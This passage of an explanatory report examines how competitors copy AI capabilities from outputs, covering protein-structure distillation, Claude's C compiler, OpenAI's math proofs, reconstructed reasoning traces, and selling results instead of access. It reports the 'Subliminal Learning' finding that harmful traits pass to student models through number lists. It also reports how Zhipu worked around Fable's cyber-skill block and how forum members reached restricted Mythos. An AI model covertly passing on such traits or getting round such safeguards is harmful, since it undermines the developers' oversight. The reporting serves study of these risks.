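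### A student that does AlphaFold's own job

ESM-IF1 couldn't replace AlphaFold because it does a different task. Apple's *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer case of copying because, like AlphaFold, it predicts structures from sequences. Its training set had about 160,000 experimental structures and 8.6 million predicted ones. The predicted structures came from a collection that combines the AlphaFold database with predictions from Meta's ESMFold.

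AlphaFold 2 relies on components designed for proteins and looks up related proteins before making a prediction. SimpleFold does neither and is built from the same general-purpose blocks as a language model, although it also uses an existing protein language model to read the sequence. On a fairly easy set of 183 proteins, it scored 0.837 for similarity to the true structure, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.863 for AlphaFold 2. On 70 harder proteins from a prediction contest, it scored 0.720 and AlphaFold 2 scored 0.845.

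So a developer with enough of AlphaFold's output could get fairly close to it on ordinary proteins without copying its design. More output might not have closed the rest of the gap. A SimpleFold model of about half the size, trained on only 2 million structures, scored 0.835 and 0.712 on the same two tests.

Training on predicted structures is now routine. *SeedFold* (2025) used 26.5 million structures, including 3.3 million from the AlphaFold database, which was 147 times as many structures as its experimental data contained. Researchers have also trained models on the confidence scores that AlphaFold 2 gives with each prediction. *AlphaFold Distillation for Protein Design* trained a student model to estimate these scores from the sequence alone, much as UltraRM was trained to predict GPT-4's ratings.

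### AlphaFold 3 and its terms

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. DeepMind was much more protective of it. The paper in *Nature* described the method in detail but came without code, and researchers could use the model only through a free website. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. *Nature* replied that biosecurity is one of the things it considers when deciding whether to require code, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). DeepMind said the website balanced access for researchers against protecting commercial interests, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic was already using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs.

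AlphaFold Server was designed to limit the spread of the model's capabilities, and its restrictions go well beyond withholding the parameters. According to EMBL-EBI's guide, *AlphaFold Server*, users can't do commercial work with it and can choose small molecules only from a fixed list of biologically common ones, so a drug company can't test its own compounds. Each user gets 30 jobs a day. The terms also forbid using the output to train similar models, and anyone who publishes a prediction has to attach a notice that the terms still apply.

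The job limit would slow down an honest user more than a determined copier. At 30 jobs a day, a person with one account would need almost 25 years to collect 270,000 predictions. A thousand accounts could collect them in nine days, and some of the companies accused of copying Claude had more than 20,000 accounts.

In November 2024, DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code for non-commercial use and began giving the parameters to academics on request. The request form, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, still forbids using the output to train any similar system for predicting biomolecular structures.

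### How others rebuilt AlphaFold 3

By then, others had rebuilt AlphaFold 3. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024. On a test of predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, it succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3, according to Maginative's *Chai Discovery Releases Powerful New Open AI Model for Molecular Structure Prediction*. MIT's Boltz-1 followed in November, and ByteDance published a paper on its version, Protenix, in January 2025. Wang and colleagues describe all three as reproductions of AlphaFold 3's architecture.

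Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues report in *Boltz-1* that they started from the method described in the supplement to DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 paper but used no training data from AlphaFold 3 itself. They trained on the public experimental structures released before the end of September 2021, the same cutoff DeepMind had used, and on about 270,000 structures released by OpenFold, a project that had rebuilt AlphaFold 2. For most of the training, they drew equally from the two sources.

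They followed the published description closely enough to find apparent mistakes in it. For example, one type of layer in the description lacked a standard connection that makes networks easier to train. They suspected that some of the mistakes were only reporting errors. They also needed only about a quarter of the computing time DeepMind had used.

Work on Boltz-1 took four months, and one of the hardest parts was sorting out the inconsistencies in the Protein Data Bank, according to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1 open source model predicting biomolecular structures*. This fits the prediction in the scientists' protest letter that turning the description into working code would take months. The scientists presented this as a waste of researchers' time, but a few months is a short lead for a company trying to protect a drug discovery business.

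Wohlwend and colleagues had requested AlphaFold 3's parameters but hadn't received them when they wrote their paper, so they compared Boltz-1 with Chai-1 instead. The two performed about equally well. The claim that Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3 therefore depended partly on Chai-1 having matched it.

Boltz-1, at least, gained much more from DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 3's method than from the model's output. The ban on training with that output protected little, because anyone could use a good substitute by combining experimental structures with predictions from AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had given away. AlphaFold 3's output might still have made the copies better. We can't tell from the published models, because the teams that built them had good reason to obey the terms.

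### Isomorphic keeps the method too

Isomorphic Labs withheld both the method and the output of its next system, IsoDDE. In February 2026, it published *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*, a 27-page report on the "drug design engine" it uses to develop medicines. On a set of small molecules and proteins unlike those seen in training, IsoDDE succeeded 50% of the time and AlphaFold 3 about 23%, according to Dubach's *AI can now design drugs in seconds*. IsoDDE also did better at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets and how tightly a drug would bind.

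The IsoDDE report gives the scores but very little detail on how to achieve them. "We know nothing of the details," the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi told *Nature*, in an article Scientific American republished as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Morehead points out in *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* that there is also no API, so outsiders can't check the results.

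How long this secrecy will protect Isomorphic depends partly on where IsoDDE's accuracy comes from. The company says it uses public data, synthetic data and data it tries to license. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, noted that Isomorphic had worked hard to access pharmaceutical companies' private structures, and that nobody outside the company knows how much these helped. If they helped a lot, a competitor without such data may not be able to catch up. Gabriele Corso, one of Boltz-1's developers, doubts that private data mattered much, because his own team was still making gains with public data.

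A partial answer came five months later, in July 2026, when the OpenDDE project at Aureka AI Research released an open model and said it had reached IsoDDE's level of accuracy. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes the model, which the team built using public data, including many predicted structures, and about 414,000 processor-hours. On a new set of antibodies, the model predicted 66.4% of the interfaces acceptably, compared with 51.0% for the best earlier open model.

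The claim needs some qualification, since IsoDDE still scores slightly higher in the team's own comparison of antibody results. OpenDDE focuses on proteins and antibodies, and its developers don't claim that it is good at placing small molecules or ranking how well they bind. In their early analyses, performance on one of these tasks was a poor predictor of performance on the other. Small molecules are an important part of Isomorphic's business, and that part of IsoDDE has no confirmed open equivalent. A competitor, Deep Origin (2026), says it had already matched IsoDDE's score on the small-molecule test in August 2025, but its model is also proprietary.

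OpenDDE's developers had neither IsoDDE's output nor a description of its method, but they did have a published score, which Corso called "a new baseline to match". Isomorphic could hardly have kept its scores private while trying to convince investors and partners that the system works.

### Drug programs and trials

Isomorphic makes money by designing drugs with pharmaceutical companies. It has agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and in November 2026 it announced another with MSD, known as Merck in the United States (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). According to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026), Isomorphic will supply predictions and designs for small-molecule cancer drugs. MSD will supply some of its own data and be responsible for developing and selling any resulting drug.

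None of these molecules had reached patients by then. In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI* that Isomorphic was preparing for its first human trials. AiSeek says the company had hoped to start by the end of 2025 and later moved the goal to the end of 2026. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on November 17, it reported good preclinical results in cancer and immunology but described trials as still to come.

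### What patents and trials reveal

Isomorphic can't keep a drug secret forever. To patent a molecule, a company has to disclose its structure and explain how to make it. The application normally becomes public 18 months after the first filing, often before the drug has been tested in many people. The application usually covers a family of related molecules and gives laboratory results for some of them.

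The public record of a clinical trial lists the disease, the doses, the number of patients and what the researchers will measure, but it may identify the drug only by a code. When the results come out, competitors learn whether acting on the drug's target in the body helps patients, which is one of the most expensive things to find out in drug development.

A rival's chemists can start from a drug candidate's published structure, change it enough to avoid the patent, and aim for the same target knowing that the approach works. Companies made such follow-on drugs long before AI.

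Learning to design the next drug is much harder. The patent shows the molecules the company chose to disclose, but not what the system predicted about them, which alternatives it ranked lower, or why. A rival that trains on the laboratory results learns from the company's experiments rather than from its AI system, and could learn much the same from any other company's patents.

A single molecule also contains very little information. Chemists often estimate that there are about $10^{60}$ possible small molecules that could work as drugs. Choosing one of them carries at most

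$$\log_2 10^{60} \approx 199 \text{ bits}$$

or about as much as 12 tokens of text. A training run needs many such examples. The smallest set of predicted structures that worked well for protein design had 100,000, and Boltz-1 used about 270,000 as well as the experimental ones.

The table shows how long a rival would need to collect 100,000 examples if a company discloses ten drug candidates a year, each patent gives results for 200 related molecules, and the company and its partner make and test 1,000 designs for each candidate. Ten candidates a year is a generous assumption for a company that has not started a trial.

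| What the rival can see | Examples per year | Years to reach 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The final candidates | 10 | 10,000 |
| All molecules with results in the patents | 2,000 | 50 |
| Every design tested | 10,000 | 10 |

These numbers are only illustrative, and designing drugs may take more or fewer examples than designing proteins. A rival would need fewer if it started from an open model such as Boltz-2, which already predicts how tightly molecules bind. Training *s1* took only a thousand reasoning traces, but those traces included every step of the work, while a patent includes almost none.

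### What partners can see

A pharmaceutical partner is in a much better position than the public to copy the system. It may receive the system's predictions along with its designs, and if it makes and tests the molecules itself, it also knows which ones failed. Failed designs are valuable for training because a model trained only on good molecules can't learn to tell them from bad ones. The laboratory results also show where the system's predictions were wrong. A partner's records are therefore closer to an agent trajectory than to a finished result, although they don't show how the system arrived at each design.

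The partner can also influence what the system works on, since each program starts from a disease or target that interests the partner. But it can run only a few programs, and each takes months or years to produce results. A thousand tested designs for one target could help the partner adapt an open model to that target, just as 8,000 agent trajectories about Django were enough to train a Django specialist. Those designs would do little to improve the model on unrelated proteins.

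The contract determines what a partner may keep and whether it may train on it. These restrictions are easier to enforce than a website's terms because Isomorphic has only a few partners and knows who they are. Each partner also expects to earn money from the drugs, so it has more to lose from a dispute than someone with a fake account.

Isomorphic also gets information from its partners. Its president, Max Jaderberg, told *Nature* that the company has built separate versions of IsoDDE for work with partners, using different sources of data. The MSD agreement gives Isomorphic access to curated data that a competitor can't download, so selling drug programs could improve its models more than it helps anyone copy them.

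## Finished code and mathematical proofs

A competitor can learn a good deal from source code and mathematical proofs without access to the model that wrote them, because they show much of the reasoning behind them and a computer can check them. A molecule, by contrast, doesn't show how its designer chose it. In 2026, Anthropic published a compiler that a team of Claude agents had written, and OpenAI published 722 math papers by a model it hadn't released.

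### Four ways to deliver a program

A company whose AI writes software can keep the finished program on its own servers and let customers use it over the internet. It can also give customers a compiled program, which is a file of machine instructions they run themselves, or the source code, which is the text programmers read and edit. A full repository contains the source code, tests, documentation and a history of saved changes (commits).

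| Form | What a competitor can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Responses to its own inputs | Compare a copy with the original, within the seller's usage limits |
| Compiled program | Machine instructions, usually without the original names and comments | Compare without limits, and work out parts of the design |
| Source code | The whole finished program | Train on the code, or break it to make practice tasks |
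| Repository with tests and history | The order of the work and many of the fixes as well | Turn past changes into practice tasks that a computer can score |

### The compiler Claude wrote

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler for the C language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, could compile Linux for three types of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections. Anthropic published the compiler in February 2026.

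Carlini spent most of the effort on tests, because the agents worked without supervision and would solve the wrong problem if the tests were poor. Linux was especially difficult. It is one huge program, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, a standard free compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the result worked, the bug wasn't in Claude's share of the files, and if it failed, the script could move more files to GCC to narrow the search. This method needs only a working copy of GCC, not its source code. A competitor could check its own code against a rival's compiled program in the same way.

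Anthropic released the source code with its commit history. The project's GitHub page, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, shows 3,982 commits, along with tests, design documents and notes on future work. Its overview of the contents doesn't list logs of the agents' sessions. At around 10 tokens per line, the finished code is about a million tokens long, or less than 1% of what the agents wrote. The commit history contains some of the rest, such as which task each agent claimed, because agents claimed tasks by adding small text files to the repository.

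### Turning a repository into practice tasks

Suppose that one commit in a repository fixed the way a compiler handles loops and added a test for it. A competitor can turn that commit into a practice task in four steps:

1. Restore the code from just before the commit, but keep the new test.
2. Run all the tests on both versions. The task is defined by the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code.
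3. Give the student model the old code and a description of the problem, without the fix.
4. Run the tests on the student's version, and reward it if the failing tests now pass and no others have broken.

Each of the main tests in the Claude compiler's repository is a short C program paired with its expected output and exit code, so scoring an attempt takes only a few commands. The original fix can serve as an example for supervised fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning doesn't need it. If the commit history is missing, a competitor can put bugs into working code, as *SWE-smith* did, or delete a function and have the student model rewrite it.

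The Claude compiler probably adds little to what competitors already have. Even if every commit became a task, there would be fewer than a tenth as many tasks as the 50,000 in *SWE-smith*, which came from free software written by people. The code isn't exceptional either. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, found the project more like "a competent textbook implementation" than experimental research, in a review Willison quotes in *The Claude C Compiler*. Carlini says the code is well below the standard of an expert Rust programmer, and that the programs the compiler produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off.

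A competitor might learn more from Carlini's article than from the repository, because the article explains how to run the agents in a loop, divide the work and write tests that keep them on track. Boltz-1's developers likewise relied on AlphaFold 3's published method rather than its output. A repository would be more useful if it contained better software than people write, or a kind of software that isn't available for free.

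### What OpenAI published

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver of that region.

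A proof for human readers can skip steps and contain mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days over a sign error, as Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs. For 300 of the remaining 719 papers, OpenAI also supplied a formal proof of the main result in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. A very simple Lean proof looks like this:

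`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

The part before `:=` states that the order of addition doesn't matter for whole numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a known result. Lean accepts the line only if the proof establishes the statement.

OpenAI published much less about how the model found the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes 10 summaries of the model's reasoning, and Leech and colleagues found prompts for only the same ten results. The prompts may not have been very elaborate, since Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

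The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. One of the longer papers, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long, or about 50,000 tokens at roughly 800 tokens a page. That is 0.25% to 5% of what the model wrote for an average result. The rest would include failed approaches, which a published proof leaves out.

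The release also omits most of the failures. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made publishable progress on only about 9%.

### Training a prover on checked proofs

Because Lean can check any proof, a model can produce its own training data. *Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) used language models to translate ordinary math problems into 1.64 million formal statements. An existing prover attempted them, and the researchers trained a new prover on the proofs that Lean accepted. The new prover could prove some statements that the old one couldn't, so they added its proofs to the training set and repeated the process. They ended up with proofs of more than 800,000 statements.

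The final prover learned from these proofs by supervised fine-tuning alone. It solved 57.6% of miniF2F, a set of mostly competition-style problems, with 32 attempts at each. DeepSeek's earlier prover, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning as well as supervised fine-tuning, solved 50.0%. Much stronger provers have appeared since, but the experiment shows that a large set of checked proofs is good training material even without the reasoning that led to them.

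It also shows that a competitor doesn't need to get those proofs from a rival. OpenAI's 300 formal proofs are a tiny number compared with 800,000, and a competitor can make easy proofs by the million. OpenAI's proofs are valuable because they are so much harder. A competitor could use them in at least three ways:

- **As problems to practice on.** Someone who tried all 4,000 of OpenAI's problems would spend most of their computation on ones the model couldn't solve. The release shows which problems are within reach and, where the question was whether a statement is true or false, which of the two to prove.
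- **As a source of easier problems.** Long formal proofs usually consist of many intermediate results, called lemmas. A student that can't prove the final theorem may be able to prove some of the lemmas, so it has successes to learn from.
- **As new mathematics.** A model trained on the papers can use their methods in other proofs. Four other papers in the release cite the result on the zeta function, and Leech and colleagues link to a further paper that builds on it.

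A competitor can also convert the other papers into Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported in November that AI's ability to do this is changing mathematics. A conversion that slightly misstates a theorem may lose mathematicians' interest, but a correct proof of the wrong statement can still be used for training.

At the prices Leech and colleagues estimate, the computation behind all 372 results would have cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars, not counting failed attempts. A large AI company could afford that, but it couldn't have bought the results from OpenAI because the model wasn't for sale. Nobody has published a comparison of provers trained with and without these papers, so how much training on them helps is unknown.

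### Reconstructing the thinking behind a finished text

Earlier experiments reconstructed a closed model's reasoning from answers and summaries that the copier had requested. The same idea can work on text that the copier found rather than requested. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) started with good stories, essays and other writing and looked for reasoning that could have led to each piece (*Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*).

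To judge a proposed line of reasoning, they measured how much easier it made the text to predict. If $x$ is the request, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ a finished text of $n$ tokens, the measure is the text's perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x,z)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})\right)$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty about the next token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely tokens. If a plan for a story lowers the perplexity to 6, the plan explains some of the author's choices.

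An open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote a first draft of the reasoning for each text. It then wrote more detailed versions of one passage at a time, and the program kept whichever version gave the lowest perplexity. The prompts encouraged phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and prohibited copying from the finished text, which matters because a plan that repeated the whole story would get an excellent score.

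The texts came from a Reddit writing forum, out-of-copyright books and public datasets, some of which contain AI-written answers. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 20,000 traces and added math, science and programming examples from *OpenThoughts*, for a total of 37,000. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on these to make DeepWriter-8B. The table gives scores out of 100 on very long texts (LongBench-Write), story continuations (HelloBench) and professional and creative writing (WritingBench, averaged over its six subject areas).

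| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-8B, an earlier open model | 76.5 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepWriter-8B, first-draft traces | 83.2 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B, without the writing examples | 82.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 78.7 |

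An 8-billion-parameter model thus came fairly close to GPT-4o at writing without training on GPT-4o's reasoning. Searching for better traces added 3.8 points on WritingBench compared with training on first-draft traces for the same texts. The traces' total contribution is less clear. Removing the writing examples lowered the score by 9.2 points, but this removed the stories and essays as well as the traces, and Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on the texts alone.

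Other AI models graded all three tests, and they may reward a style that readers wouldn't. Llama-3.1-8B struggled to learn from the traces in early trials, so some of the method's success may come from reasoning that Qwen's base model had already learned. Like the reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning, the traces can be useful even if they don't match what the author was thinking.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, applied the method to finished software. They took about 300,000 GitHub repositories and had a small Qwen model simulate how a team of agents might have written each one, including the plan, the order of the files and the reasoning behind each file. To limit invented details, they gave the model the real file structure and replaced the code it wrote with the real code. They then refined the reasoning with the same kind of search.

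Zeng and colleagues continued training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens and varied only 12% of the text, which was either raw code from the repositories or the reconstructed work. The model trained on the reconstructed work scored 0.2 to 1.7 points higher on two tests of handling long documents. They also report gains in programming and agent skills. The improvement on long documents is small, but the training needed neither a closed model nor any record of how the programmers had worked. If a company sells source code but keeps its agent trajectories private, a competitor can try the same method on the code it bought.

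### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All of these methods use what a competitor can see in an artifact. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model's output can carry traits that nobody can see in it. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing any response that contained more than numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favorite animal, this copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

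Harmful traits could pass the same way. In another test, the teacher was a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly harmful after being trained to write insecure code. Its student was trained only on number lists without suggestive entries such as 666, but it gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions. An animal preference could also pass through short computer programs, so the effect isn't limited to numbers.

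The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, training a Qwen model on GPT-4.1 nano's numbers didn't give it a preference for owls. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could pass preferences to each other and reportedly started training from the same parameters.

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a short proof. Suppose that both models start from parameters $\theta_0$ and that extra training moved the teacher a small distance $\epsilon$ in the direction $d$. For a given input, let $J$ describe how the shared base model's outputs change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\epsilon Jd$. When the student takes a small training step to reduce that difference, its parameters move in the direction $\epsilon J^{\top}Jd$. The overlap between this direction and the teacher's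 is

$$d\cdot \epsilon J^{\top}Jd=\epsilon\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, and usually moves it closer. If the student has a different base model, its parameters affect its outputs in a different way, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A competitor with its own base model therefore learns mostly what the text of a program or proof shows. DeepSeek or Alibaba could train on the Claude compiler without picking up Claude's unrelated skills or habits, including those from its safety training. A company that builds its product by fine-tuning an open-weight model is more exposed, because a competitor can download the same base and train it on the product's output.

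It isn't clear how much ability could leak this way. In a small experiment, a student model recognized handwritten digits with more than 50% accuracy without ever training on a digit or a label. The student and its teacher started from the same parameters, and the student learned to copy the teacher's numerical outputs, which were unrelated to the digits, on images of random noise. But the tests with language models covered preferences and harmful behavior, not skills such as programming or mathematics.

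## Selling results instead of access

A company worried about copying can keep its best model private and sell only what the model makes, as Isomorphic Labs does with drug designs. Whether this would limit the spread of other capabilities depends on how else competitors could get them and how much revenue the company would give up.

### The safety argument

A model is both a file people can copy and a tool they can use, as Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access*, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, an early language model it offered to approved users through an API. *Structured Access* describes two kinds of rules. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building their own version, and can include a limit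 on how many questions each user may ask.

Shevlane considers publishing part of a system a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the complete system.

Selling results restricts customers more than structured access usually does, because they never use the tool themselves. Shevlane mentions two examples. Some laboratories print DNA to order and need to screen the orders, because a customer could use the DNA to make a bioweapon. In 2020, before biologists could run AlphaFold 2 themselves, DeepMind gave them its predictions for proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19.

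Structured access protects a model's parameters much better than it protects what competitors can learn from its outputs, because a customer who loses access still has the outputs.

### The commercial argument

The commercial argument for selling results is based on how cheap access is. A fast programmer who writes 400 lines of working code in an eight-hour day and charges $100 an hour costs $2 a line. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3.5-turbo, so a line of ten tokens cost $0.00002, or 100,000 times less. If a model could do the whole job, selling access at that price would seem foolish. Its owner could do programming work itself, charge a bit less than human programmers and keep the difference, or build its own software and sell each program to thousands of customers.

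The gap between what the AI costs and what a person charges is much smaller for finished work, because an agent reads and discards far more text than it delivers. The C compiler that Claude agents wrote in 2026 cost about 20 cents a line, a tenth of what a programmer would charge. The model's owner can charge close to human prices only until someone else offers the same work from a similar model.

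In July 2026, Alex Kantrowitz made a newer version of the argument in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. If one or two companies have a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several are tied, competition drives down the price of access, and the profits go to whoever builds the best products. Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a narrow lead, so they may do best to keep their newest models private and use them to build products that rivals can't match with older models.

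Together, the two arguments rest on four premises:

1. Finished results give competitors much less to train on than access does.
2. Competitors can't easily get the capability some other way.
3. The company earns about as much from results as from access, or can afford the difference.
4. Customers and the public can do without direct access to the model.

### How much less results teach

Competitors can usually learn less from results than from access, but how much less depends on the field. A drug molecule reveals almost nothing about how its designer chose it, while a competitor can turn a software repository into practice tasks and a formal proof into easier problems.

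The price of results also limits copying. If a company charged $50,000 for each custom program, buying 5,000 of them would cost $250 million. *SWE-smith* trained its student model on about that many Claude trajectories. Collecting 5,000 trajectories of 19,000 tokens each through an API would cost roughly $15,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. Mass-market software is far cheaper than custom work, but every buyer gets the same program.

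A company that sells access to a model's ordinary skills, but only results in dangerous fields, may still let competitors copy the dangerous skills. Anthropic reports that in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores, but the finding fits the earlier experiment in which math traces raised a student model's science score. If the finding holds generally, a company would have to withhold access to the whole model to protect its dangerous skills, including access to the skills most customers want.

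### Mythos, a model for selected customers

The closest real test is Mythos, a line of Anthropic models with strong cybersecurity skills. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June these organizations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 more. The latest version is open to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

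Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos while seven Chinese companies were targeting its generally available models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that selling results instead of access limits copying.

Anthropic restricted who could buy access to Mythos but left the form of its output mostly unchanged, and customers still use the model themselves. To sell only results, Anthropic would have to scan each customer's software itself and send back a list of flaws.

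Anthropic may also have missed some use of the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. They were still using it about two weeks later. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly didn't use it for cyberattacks, and nothing suggests they trained a model on its output. But if a few forum members could gain access, a well-funded competitor might be able to as well.

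Competitors also had an easier target in Fable 5.1, which anyone in a supported country can buy. mythos.one's guide *How to Use Claude Mythos* says Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. If that is right, a competitor could copy most of Mythos's capabilities from Fable and would have little reason to attack Mythos.

### Fable and the blocked cyber skills

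Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's cyber skills tested whether a company can withhold one capability from a product it sells to the general public. Zhipu's researchers had used public lists of software vulnerabilities to write hacking puzzles, and they wanted a strong model's solutions as training data. According to Anthropic, after giving up on Fable they collected solutions from another American company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

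Zhipu therefore still got the same kind of training data. The data may have been of lower quality, which would have slowed Zhipu down a little, but we can't tell because Anthropic doesn't report how good Zhipu's next model, GLM 5.3, became at hacking.

The block also covered only some subjects. Johnson notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the White House didn't explain how it knew Moonshot had distilled Fable. In its September disclosure, Anthropic describes a large Moonshot campaign but says only one of the disclosed cases, apparently Zhipu's, involved Fable or Mythos. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether competitors copied Fable's other skills.

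Filters like Fable's work best when a request is clearly dangerous. In biology, the same question can come from someone designing a drug or someone designing a toxin, and Anthropic found that its filters let through advanced research that could serve either purpose. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology skills is through programs for vetted users.

### The pause of November 2026

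On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring.

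The stated reason for the pause was misuse rather than copying, and Anthropic plans to resume releases once the classifiers improve. Still, the pause keeps a new model's output away from both customers and competitors. It also shows a practical difficulty with selling results, because a company that doesn't yet trust a model enough to let its own staff use it freely can't safely build products with it.

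Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, partly to make the parameters harder to steal. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him describing American frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so even six weeks is a significant delay. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the stock had been trading for less than two weeks, and one morning's price is weak evidence of how much the delay will hurt Anthropic in the long term.

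An earlier delay may have been more expensive. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and that this had "real commercial consequences".

### Other ways to get the capability

Even a company that sold no output would eventually lose its lead. Competitors can work out a capability on their own, as DeepSeek says it largely did when it matched o1 in math within four months. They can also use published methods, which helped Boltz-1's developers more than AlphaFold 3's output did. Departing employees take their know-how with them, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that would bar workers from joining a competitor.

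Selling only results doesn't prevent theft of the model's parameters either. It might make theft more attractive, because competitors could no longer buy access to the model.

The hardest problem is that other companies may keep selling access. If Anthropic sold only finished software, programmers who wanted a coding agent would go to OpenAI or Google, and so would anyone collecting trajectories. The first company to stop selling access would lose customers and might barely slow the copiers. The leading companies could agree to stop together, but that agreement could violate antitrust law.

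### When selling results would pay

An invented example shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a company could earn $3 billion a month by selling access to a new model, and that competitors would catch up after 8 months, partly by training on its output. If it sold only products built with the model, it would earn $2 billion a month, but competitors would need longer. Leaving out costs, and assuming that the revenue stops when the lead ends, products bring in as much as access if

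$$\text{lead with products}=8\times\frac{3}{2}=12\text{ months}$$

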